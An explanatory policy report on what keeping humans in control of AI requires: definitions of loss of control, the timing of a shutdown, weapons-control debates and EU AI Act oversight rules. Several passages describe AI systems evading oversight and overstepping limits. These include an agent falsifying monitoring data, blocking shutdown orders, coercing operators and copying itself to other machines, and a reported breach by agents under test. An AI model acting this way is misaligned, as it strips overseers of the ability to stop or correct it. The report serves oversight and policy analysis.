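# Keeping humans in control of advanced AI: what the policy goal requires in practice

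## What human control means and why stopping a system takes time

Human control of artificial intelligence means that identified people can direct, limit and stop an AI system, and can ensure that their decisions take effect. Governments and AI companies have made this a policy goal, usually in a single sentence saying that humans must stay in control of advanced AI or act as its stewards. That leaves open which people should have control, over which system, with what powers, and how fast those powers must work to stop a system before it does damage.

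The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers train frontier models in large data centres, and they or their customers then serve the models, meaning they run them for active use. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving takes far less computing power than training. The sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. It may run code, open accounts, send messages or pass parts of a job to other agents. These actions may take effect on other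 companies' machines, far from where the model runs, so switching off the model does not by itself close the accounts or halt the programs that the agent has left behind.

How much there is to stop depends on where people deploy the agent. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider how critical the systems an agent touches are, its access to resources such as the internet and cloud computing, and its permissions (what it may do without asking). Cloud access gives an agent opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks to acquire more computing power.

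### Stewardship, control, oversight and alignment

Stewardship is responsibility for developing and using AI on behalf of others, including people who have no say in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, did much to establish the term in AI policy. The first section of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is titled "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", but the text never defines stewardship. It calls for everyone involved in or affected by AI to practise stewardship for the benefit of "people and the planet".

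Two later principles in the OECD Recommendation come closer to control. One calls for "capacity for human agency and oversight". The other, which ministers revised in 2024 with safety in mind, calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Neither principle specifies who should hold the power or sets a time limit for using it. The Recommendation is not legally binding, though the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the principles.

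Human oversight is narrower. It is a legal duty, as in the EU AI Act, to let people monitor a system, override it and stop it. Meaningful human control, a standard from weapons policy, also requires that the human have enough information, time and power for the decision to be really theirs. Alignment concerns what the system tends to do, regardless of how much control people have over it. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, users or society.

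One of these can easily be present without another. In an invented example, a city housing office ranks applications for flats using an agent that an outside supplier runs.

- **Stewardship without control.** The office consults tenants, publishes its criteria and audits the rankings for bias. Its contract gives it no right to suspend the agent, so if the rankings go wrong tonight it can only telephone the supplier.
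- **Oversight without control.** The supplier adds a screen with an override and a stop button, as the law requires. Nobody who works after six o'clock has a login.
- **Alignment without control.** The agent ranks applicants exactly as the city would wish, and nobody could halt it if that changed.
- **Control without stewardship.** The city gets a working stop button and staff to press it at any hour, then uses the agent to push unpopular families down the list.

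People can control an AI system even when it is not aligned with their goals. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers remained in control because they could end the run whenever they liked.

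In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on the subject worries about losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and reset goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, and alignment belongs to this fourth requirement.

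This idea is wider than being able to stop a machine, and for some purposes it is more useful. A city whose staff no longer know how to allocate flats without the agent has lost control of its housing policy, even if the stop button works. The narrower meaning is more useful in an emergency, but even then, as they observe, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the housing case, humans are in control because the supplier's engineers are, but that doesn't help the city.

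### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no single official definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use the term for cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording. They distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdown because in those two cases there is an owner who can be ordered to act.

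Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition of loss of control, which requires both that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses similar wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and expressly covers people who cede control passively as well as systems that actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively undermine control.

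In September 2025, the standards body that Sheehan and Singer (2025) call China's most influential on AI in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily (2025), saw the Framework as a move from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The Framework describes a scenario of losing control but doesn't define the term. In the scenario, AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established definition in the Chinese literature when he wrote the entry on loss of control for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He proposed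 that control is lost when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. This definition is very broad, because many software bugs would meet the first condition alone.

The newest official definition of loss of control comes from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a brief on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems by agents being tested at OpenAI. Under this definition, loss of control means that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it off. It doesn't require a catastrophe or a situation that is hard to reverse.

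A hypothetical case shows the differences. An AI agent that orders stock for a warehouse starts opening accounts with new suppliers and continues after staff tell it to stop. Two days later, staff find and revoke its credentials, and the firm is left with some pallets of unwanted stock.

| Definition | What must be true | Is the warehouse a case? |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Oversight fails to constrain the system; results unintended and potentially catastrophic | Doubtful: the stakes were small |
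| Bengio and colleagues | Outside anyone's control; recovery extremely costly or impossible | No: recovery was cheap |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Self-aware AI competes with humanity for control | No |
| Tsinghua CISS | System departs from intended objectives, or humans cannot effectively intervene | Yes |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Yes, for two days |

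*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control even more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers already cannot fully predict what a model will do, so this definition comes close to describing the technology's normal condition.

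People disagree about how near the danger is partly because they set different thresholds for loss of control, though the evidence also changed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control under their demanding definition. In September the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

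The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers two situations that call for different responses, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a taxonomy on the difference. If regaining control is impossible, the only protection is resilience, meaning work done beforehand to restrict what an AI could attack. An emergency response still has a role if regaining control is only "extremely costly". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, likewise treat loss of control as a matter of degree, using two scales that Chin and colleagues summarise as severity and persistence.

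The high-bar definitions therefore describe what to avoid, but they work poorly as warnings. A rule that required a shutdown once control had become extremely costly to regain would take effect only after the easy chances to stop the system had passed. A trigger, meaning a condition set in advance that requires a pause or stop, has to use signs that appear while a stop would still work. The RAND and UN wordings come closer to this, but neither specifies what a duty engineer should look for, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

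### The four things a stop needs

Stopping a system requires capability, authority, information and willingness. Capability is the technical means to halt it. Authority is the recognised right to order the halt. Information means knowing that something is wrong, which system is responsible and where it is running. Willingness is readiness to give the order and accept the consequences. All four are necessary, so a firm with an excellent off switch still cannot stop a system if no one has the authority to use it.

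Having the technical means to stop an AI system is often the easy part, at least locally. In Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Michael Vermeer of RAND calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable," but says that doing the same globally would be almost impossible. Even locally, Vermeer doubts that firms would use the switch, because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs and the incentives are "just not aligned". Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley notes that people would have to decide whether to pull the lever, possibly before they have all the facts. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer".

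Colgan and colleagues reach a similar list by asking how the ordinary means of stopping an AI could fail, leaving the authorities to resort to cutting off its electricity. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The system may be compromised, with the developer's own credentials and monitoring turned against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold. These failures match the four requirements only roughly, since a compromised system damages both capability and information, but it is reassuring that the two lists cover much the same ground.

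Safety engineers have a more mechanical way of putting it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a method of hazard analysis called STPA, which treats safety as a matter of a controller, the feedback it gets and the commands it gives. There are four ways for the arrangement to fail:

1. The controller has correct feedback and still takes an unsafe action.
2. The controller acts unsafely because its feedback is corrupted, late or wrong.
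3. The controller gives the right command, and something blocks it or carries it out badly.
4. The command arrives, and the system does not respond as expected.

A better switch helps with the third failure and perhaps the fourth. In the first two, the switch may work perfectly, and the problem is somebody's judgement or the information available to them.

Colgan and colleagues argue that we should not expect four separate safeguards to seldom fail together if the system is working against its operators. A capable agent could deliberately make the safeguards fail at the same time by feeding operators false monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong, interfering with the computers that would carry a shutdown order, and persuading or coercing the people who would give it.

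### The stopping-time condition

An organisation can have all four and still be too late. Stopping time runs from the first sign of trouble to the point at which the system has fully stopped, and it has four parts. *Detection* lasts until somebody notices the sign. *Attribution* lasts until they know which system is causing the trouble. *Decision* lasts until a person with authority orders the stop, and *execution* until the order has taken full effect. The stop prevents serious harm only if

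detection + attribution + decision + execution < time to serious harm

with both sides counted from the same first sign.

In an invented example, an agent that handles refunds for a payments firm starts sending money to the wrong accounts. Monitoring software raises an alert after 10 minutes. Engineers need another 60 minutes to establish that the agent is responsible, rather than a thief with a stolen password. The executives with the authority to suspend it take 120 minutes to convene, hear from the engineers and lawyers, and agree. Shutting the agent down and revoking its accounts takes 20 more. The whole process takes 210 minutes, but serious harm, meaning losses the firm cannot cover, occurs after 90.

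At minute 90, the executives are 20 minutes into their two hours, and nobody has used the switch. Now suppose the firm buys a better switch.

| Change (all times in minutes) | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution | Total | Under 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 120 | 20 | 210 | No |
| Execution takes half as long | 10 | 60 | 120 | 10 | 200 | No |
| Execution is instant | 10 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 190 | No |
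| Decision is instant | 10 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 90 | No |
| Freeze refunds on the alert, investigate afterwards | 10 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 35 | Yes |

Halving execution time saves 10 minutes out of 210. A button that works instantly saves 20, but the firm is still 100 minutes too late. Even an instant decision only cuts the total to the time at which the harm occurs. The firm acts in time by changing the order of events. It agrees on a trigger beforehand, so that a duty engineer needs five minutes to check that the alert meets it, and it freezes all refunds before anyone knows the cause.

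That has a price. Freezing everything is a blunter act than stopping one agent, and some alerts will turn out to be innocent. Each false alarm holds up honest customers and gives the firm a reason to loosen the trigger, which is Vermeer's point about incentives in another form. And where people depend on a service from minute to minute, as in a hospital, a sudden stop can itself do serious harm, so the plan needs a fallback as well as a switch. (The OECD's wording, that people should be able to decommission a system *safely*, allows for this.)

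A firm can time its own procedures in a drill, but it can only estimate how long it would have before serious harm. The first sign may also be faint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, in which case weeks of the available time may pass before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before people detect the risk, so slow detection can make a system harder to stop as well as using up time.

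In the worst case, a shutdown may never be completed. Colgan and colleagues write that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks to rent cloud computing. By late October, Colgan and colleagues thought that some agents seemed able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. Such an agent is fully stopped only when it is no longer running on any machine, including those nobody has found yet.

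## Meaningful human control in weapons policy

In weapons policy, where serious harm may be seconds away, governments have argued for more than a decade about what human control must include. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

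Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because the British government had already promised always to keep human control over weapons. Thomas Nash, then the group's director, told IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that this was an important commitment, but that the country risked "sleepwalking" into accepting fully autonomous weapons unless ministers explained what it meant. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), said the word should rule out cases where a person simply presses a button when a computer prompts them. The phrase therefore excludes weapons that attack with no human involved, as well as weapons whose human operator contributes nothing to the decision to attack.

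In the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". A general who approves a six-month patrol by armed drones controls the deployment but may know nothing about any particular strike. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people soon dropped "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, so two governments could endorse it while meaning different things.

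Article 36 had no full definition of meaningful human control when it asked, in a memo to diplomats, at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful (Article 36, 2013). Moyes (2016) gave the group's answer in *Key elements of meaningful human control*: the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user must have accurate information about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings; there must be time for human judgement and a chance to intervene; and somebody must be accountable.

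### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) draws on theories of free will, which concern when an action is really a person's own, to derive two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, an outcome must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

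In a hypothetical case, enemy guns are shelling a town, and a major wants to stop them without killing civilians or the wounded. The major launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. This one recognises guns by their shape and heat. After 25 minutes it finds a gun, but an ambulance has pulled up next to the gun.

| What happens | Tracking | Tracing |
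|---|---|---|
| The munition breaks off. The major understood its limits and chose the search area to suit them. | Holds | Holds |
| The munition dives. The major knew it could not recognise ambulances and released it anyway. | Fails | Holds: the major |
| The munition breaks off, but the supplier has changed its software and nobody can now explain when it will do so. | Holds, at least this time | Fails |
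| The munition dives. Engineers knew about the ambulance problem but not about the town; the major knew about the town but not the problem. | Fails | Fails |

The last row shows the "responsibility gap" that worried the two philosophers. The knowledge needed to prevent the strike existed, but no single person had all of it. The army could fix tracking by improving the software or, more easily, by using the munition only where there could be no ambulances.

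Neither condition requires that a person approve the final dive or be able to call it off. A munition could therefore meet both conditions and still be unstoppable once released, which falls short of human control in the sense of being able to direct, limit and stop a system. Conversely, a munition whose operator has an abort button may meet neither condition. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. If the major wanted to hit the ambulance, a munition that hit it would be tracking the major's reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven avoid this result by specifying *moral* reasons, but someone must then decide which reasons are moral, and governments at war seldom agree on that.

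### A veto and one minute to use it

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

In the Tornado case, people made the decision to fire, as the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary describes. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet returning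 home.

The crew formally had control, since they could have held their fire, but they had too little of two things Moyes lists, accurate information and time. The Ministry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But to the crew, waiting seemed likely to get them killed, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been coming straight at them. An operator in that position has little other evidence to check the display against, and is even less likely to challenge it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

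A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. The war in Iraq involved few missiles but about 41,000 coalition flights within range of some 60 Patriot units. That gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control. For that to help, operators would also need better information, because an extra minute spent looking at the same wrong label is a weak safeguard.

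### The American standard: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States does not use Article 36's phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans weapons that select and attack targets on their own nor requires a human to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement about how, when and where to use a weapon can be enough, with no manual control after launch.

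The rest of the directive is more demanding than that sentence suggests. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. A weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields them.

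Senior review is not required for weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot does much the same job, so the exception removes the extra scrutiny where operators have the least time to think. The exception is sensible because a defence that had to wait for a committee would respond too late, and the testing and design rules still apply. But a rule that operators must be able to exercise judgement would have done little for the crew in Kuwait, who had only a minute to decide.

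The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not themselves weapons. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or cover law enforcement and border control. Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted that the 2023 revision kept the directive's central phrase from the 2012 original without explaining what it meant. Breaking Defense found that the revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

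The version of the directive dated 25 January 2023 may soon be replaced. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. By late September, after that deadline had passed, the government had not published a new version, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency.

### The UN talks after November 2026

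States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of arms. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore write rules without the parties having agreed that the rules would be binding.

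The draft proposed its own standard of control, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term "judgment" with Article 36's "control". Delegations were still debating what it meant in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the draft's description of an autonomous weapon, on which every later provision depended, "must not be weakened or reduced in scope" (ICRC, 2026).

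The report the experts adopted on 4 September describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. An earlier version, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had called for a "functionally integrated" combination. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change is substantive. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, some software may check it and any of several launchers may fire. Under the new wording, Sari writes, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This makes it harder to say which person is supposed to control it.

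The experts also removed requirements from the text. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed through heavy edits at the end of the session. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) says this happened over the final 15 hours. The edits removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, which had been the first item on Moyes's list in 2016. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI was also removed. According to Tan, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

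The parties then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Support was broad, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador had proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

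The review conference began on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last two days.

| Stage | What states would commit to |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument", all still in dispute |
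| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted the final wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had also worked to weaken the text. Both governments have long maintained that the existing law of war covers these weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome a minimal consensus, though that may overstate the agreement reached. The talks continue, but the parties have not agreed that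 they should result in law, and each of the 128 parties keeps its veto. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest statement by rival powers on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The statement was easier to agree on than a rule for drones would have been, because neither leader wanted to hand over that decision and neither military had to give up a weapon it was building.

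The Lima statement also leaves out the steps that inform a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision depends on sensors that report an attack, software that interprets the reports and officers who pass on the advice. A president who has minutes to respond to a false warning has much the same control over the decision as the Patriot crew had. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had committed more broadly to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* and executing a president's decision. The Lima statement also doesn't define control or give either side a way to check the other.

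Congress followed up in December 2024, when the annual defence act declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The act strengthens the American promise at home, but it does not bind China or give Beijing any information about how the American system works in practice.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

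In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract dispute over who sets the standard. Anthropic had supplied the models to the US military under an agreement worth up to $200 million that ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February.

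Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that no company could dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

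Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The courts considered whether the government had punished the company unlawfully and did not decide how much human control a weapon needs.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had a respectable argument about control. The Pentagon answers to elected officials, and an unelected supplier that can veto military operations takes control away from them. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where a model fails, and Moyes's list puts reliable technology and accurate information ahead of a person's ability to intervene. A buyer that overrules a warning about reliability may therefore have less control, even though it keeps its authority.

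OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks broke down. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit applies only where such a requirement exists. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow human judgement, which is not clearly the same as requiring human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's version would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

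The June memorandum that ordered the rewrite also bars companies from disabling models in military use without approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). There is a good case for this rule, since a model that shuts down during an operation could get soldiers killed. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault must also wait for approval, even if it has the technical means to stop the model, and the wait adds to the stopping time.

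### Does vague wording help?

Diplomats defend loose language on the grounds that states that would never sign a detailed rule can accept "meaningful" or "appropriate" control, keep talking and fill in the details once they trust each other more. Article 36's 2013 memo took this approach, presenting "meaningful human control" as a question for governments to answer together. According to EJIL: Talk!, the chair of the expert group made a similar case for "operating together" in 2026, saying that the new words kept the meaning of the old ones while avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently.

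Critics reply that if everyone can accept a standard, everyone can claim to meet it already. Nash made this complaint about Britain in 2013, and it also applies to a Patriot battery. The crew exercised human judgement, and a government could call the level of judgement appropriate, given how fast missiles fly. If "appropriate" can cover that case, it is hard to find a case it would exclude.

The record in Geneva supports the critics. Loose wording kept Russia and the United States in the talks for years and helped produce a text that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from. But when specific provisions were added, such as human review of targets chosen by AI, the two governments had them removed. The other states accepted the cuts in September and offered more concessions in November, but still did not get a mandate to negotiate. The states disagreed about whether to accept any binding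 limit, and changing the wording could not resolve that disagreement.

Vague wording does less harm when someone is responsible for making it specific. The Pentagon backs the loose phrase in Directive 3000.09 with required tests and sign-off by named officials. But it does not specify how many seconds an operator must have to decide, or what a weapon should do when there is less time. Engineers can measure both, so a rule could specify them. For example, when decision time falls below a stated minimum, a battery might be allowed to fire automatically only at objects on a ballistic path, which no piloted aircraft follows. Such a rule would have kept the Patriot from firing automatically at something that flew like a Tornado, though a crew with one minute to decide and a wrong label could still have fired by mistake.

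## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do, something the diplomats in Geneva could not agree to do. Like Directive 3000.09, the Act doesn't say how much time that person must have. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, public benefits and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as lifts and toys. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, including the frontier models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

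### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* puts the main duty on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It may build the safeguards in, or specify safeguards for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. In either case the overseer must be able to:

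1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

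The article covers three of the four things a stop needs. Items 1 and 3 concern information, and items 4 and 5 concern capability and, to some extent, authority. The words "safe state" also address the hospital problem, where a sudden stop would itself do harm. But the article requires only that somebody can step in, not that anyone reviews each decision, and the provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". The power to reverse an output is also worth more in some settings than in others, since a housing office can reopen a rejected application but nobody can undo a night spent in a border cell.

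The Act addresses overseers' willingness to intervene only through automation bias, and the duty there is weak because overseers must only be able to stay aware of the bias, which is not the same as resisting it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily handle. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether a tired official still questions the system's output takes an experiment.

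Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly accepts one in ten false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false match only once in a hundred. If the second checker always agrees with the first, the rate stays at one in ten. The rate for real checkers is probably somewhere in between, since they are looking at the same two similar faces and know that the system has flagged a match.

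The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

### The deployer's duties and the new dates

A provider can supply a good stop button but not the people to operate it. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The city housing office whose staff had no login after six o'clock would have trouble meeting this requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

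Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty depends on the deployer's judgement, and the article doesn't specify what evidence is enough. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it sets no maximum workload or minimum time per case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

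None of this is in force yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them days before the deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers all the high-risk obligations, so both articles are delayed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page gives the new dates.

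| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The same, for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for AI in Annex I products |

An employer that let software reject job applicants without human oversight in December 2026 would not breach either article, though it might breach data protection or discrimination law.

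### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 14 applies to AI systems used for high-risk purposes. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act regulates its provider instead. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks specific to those models that could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations.

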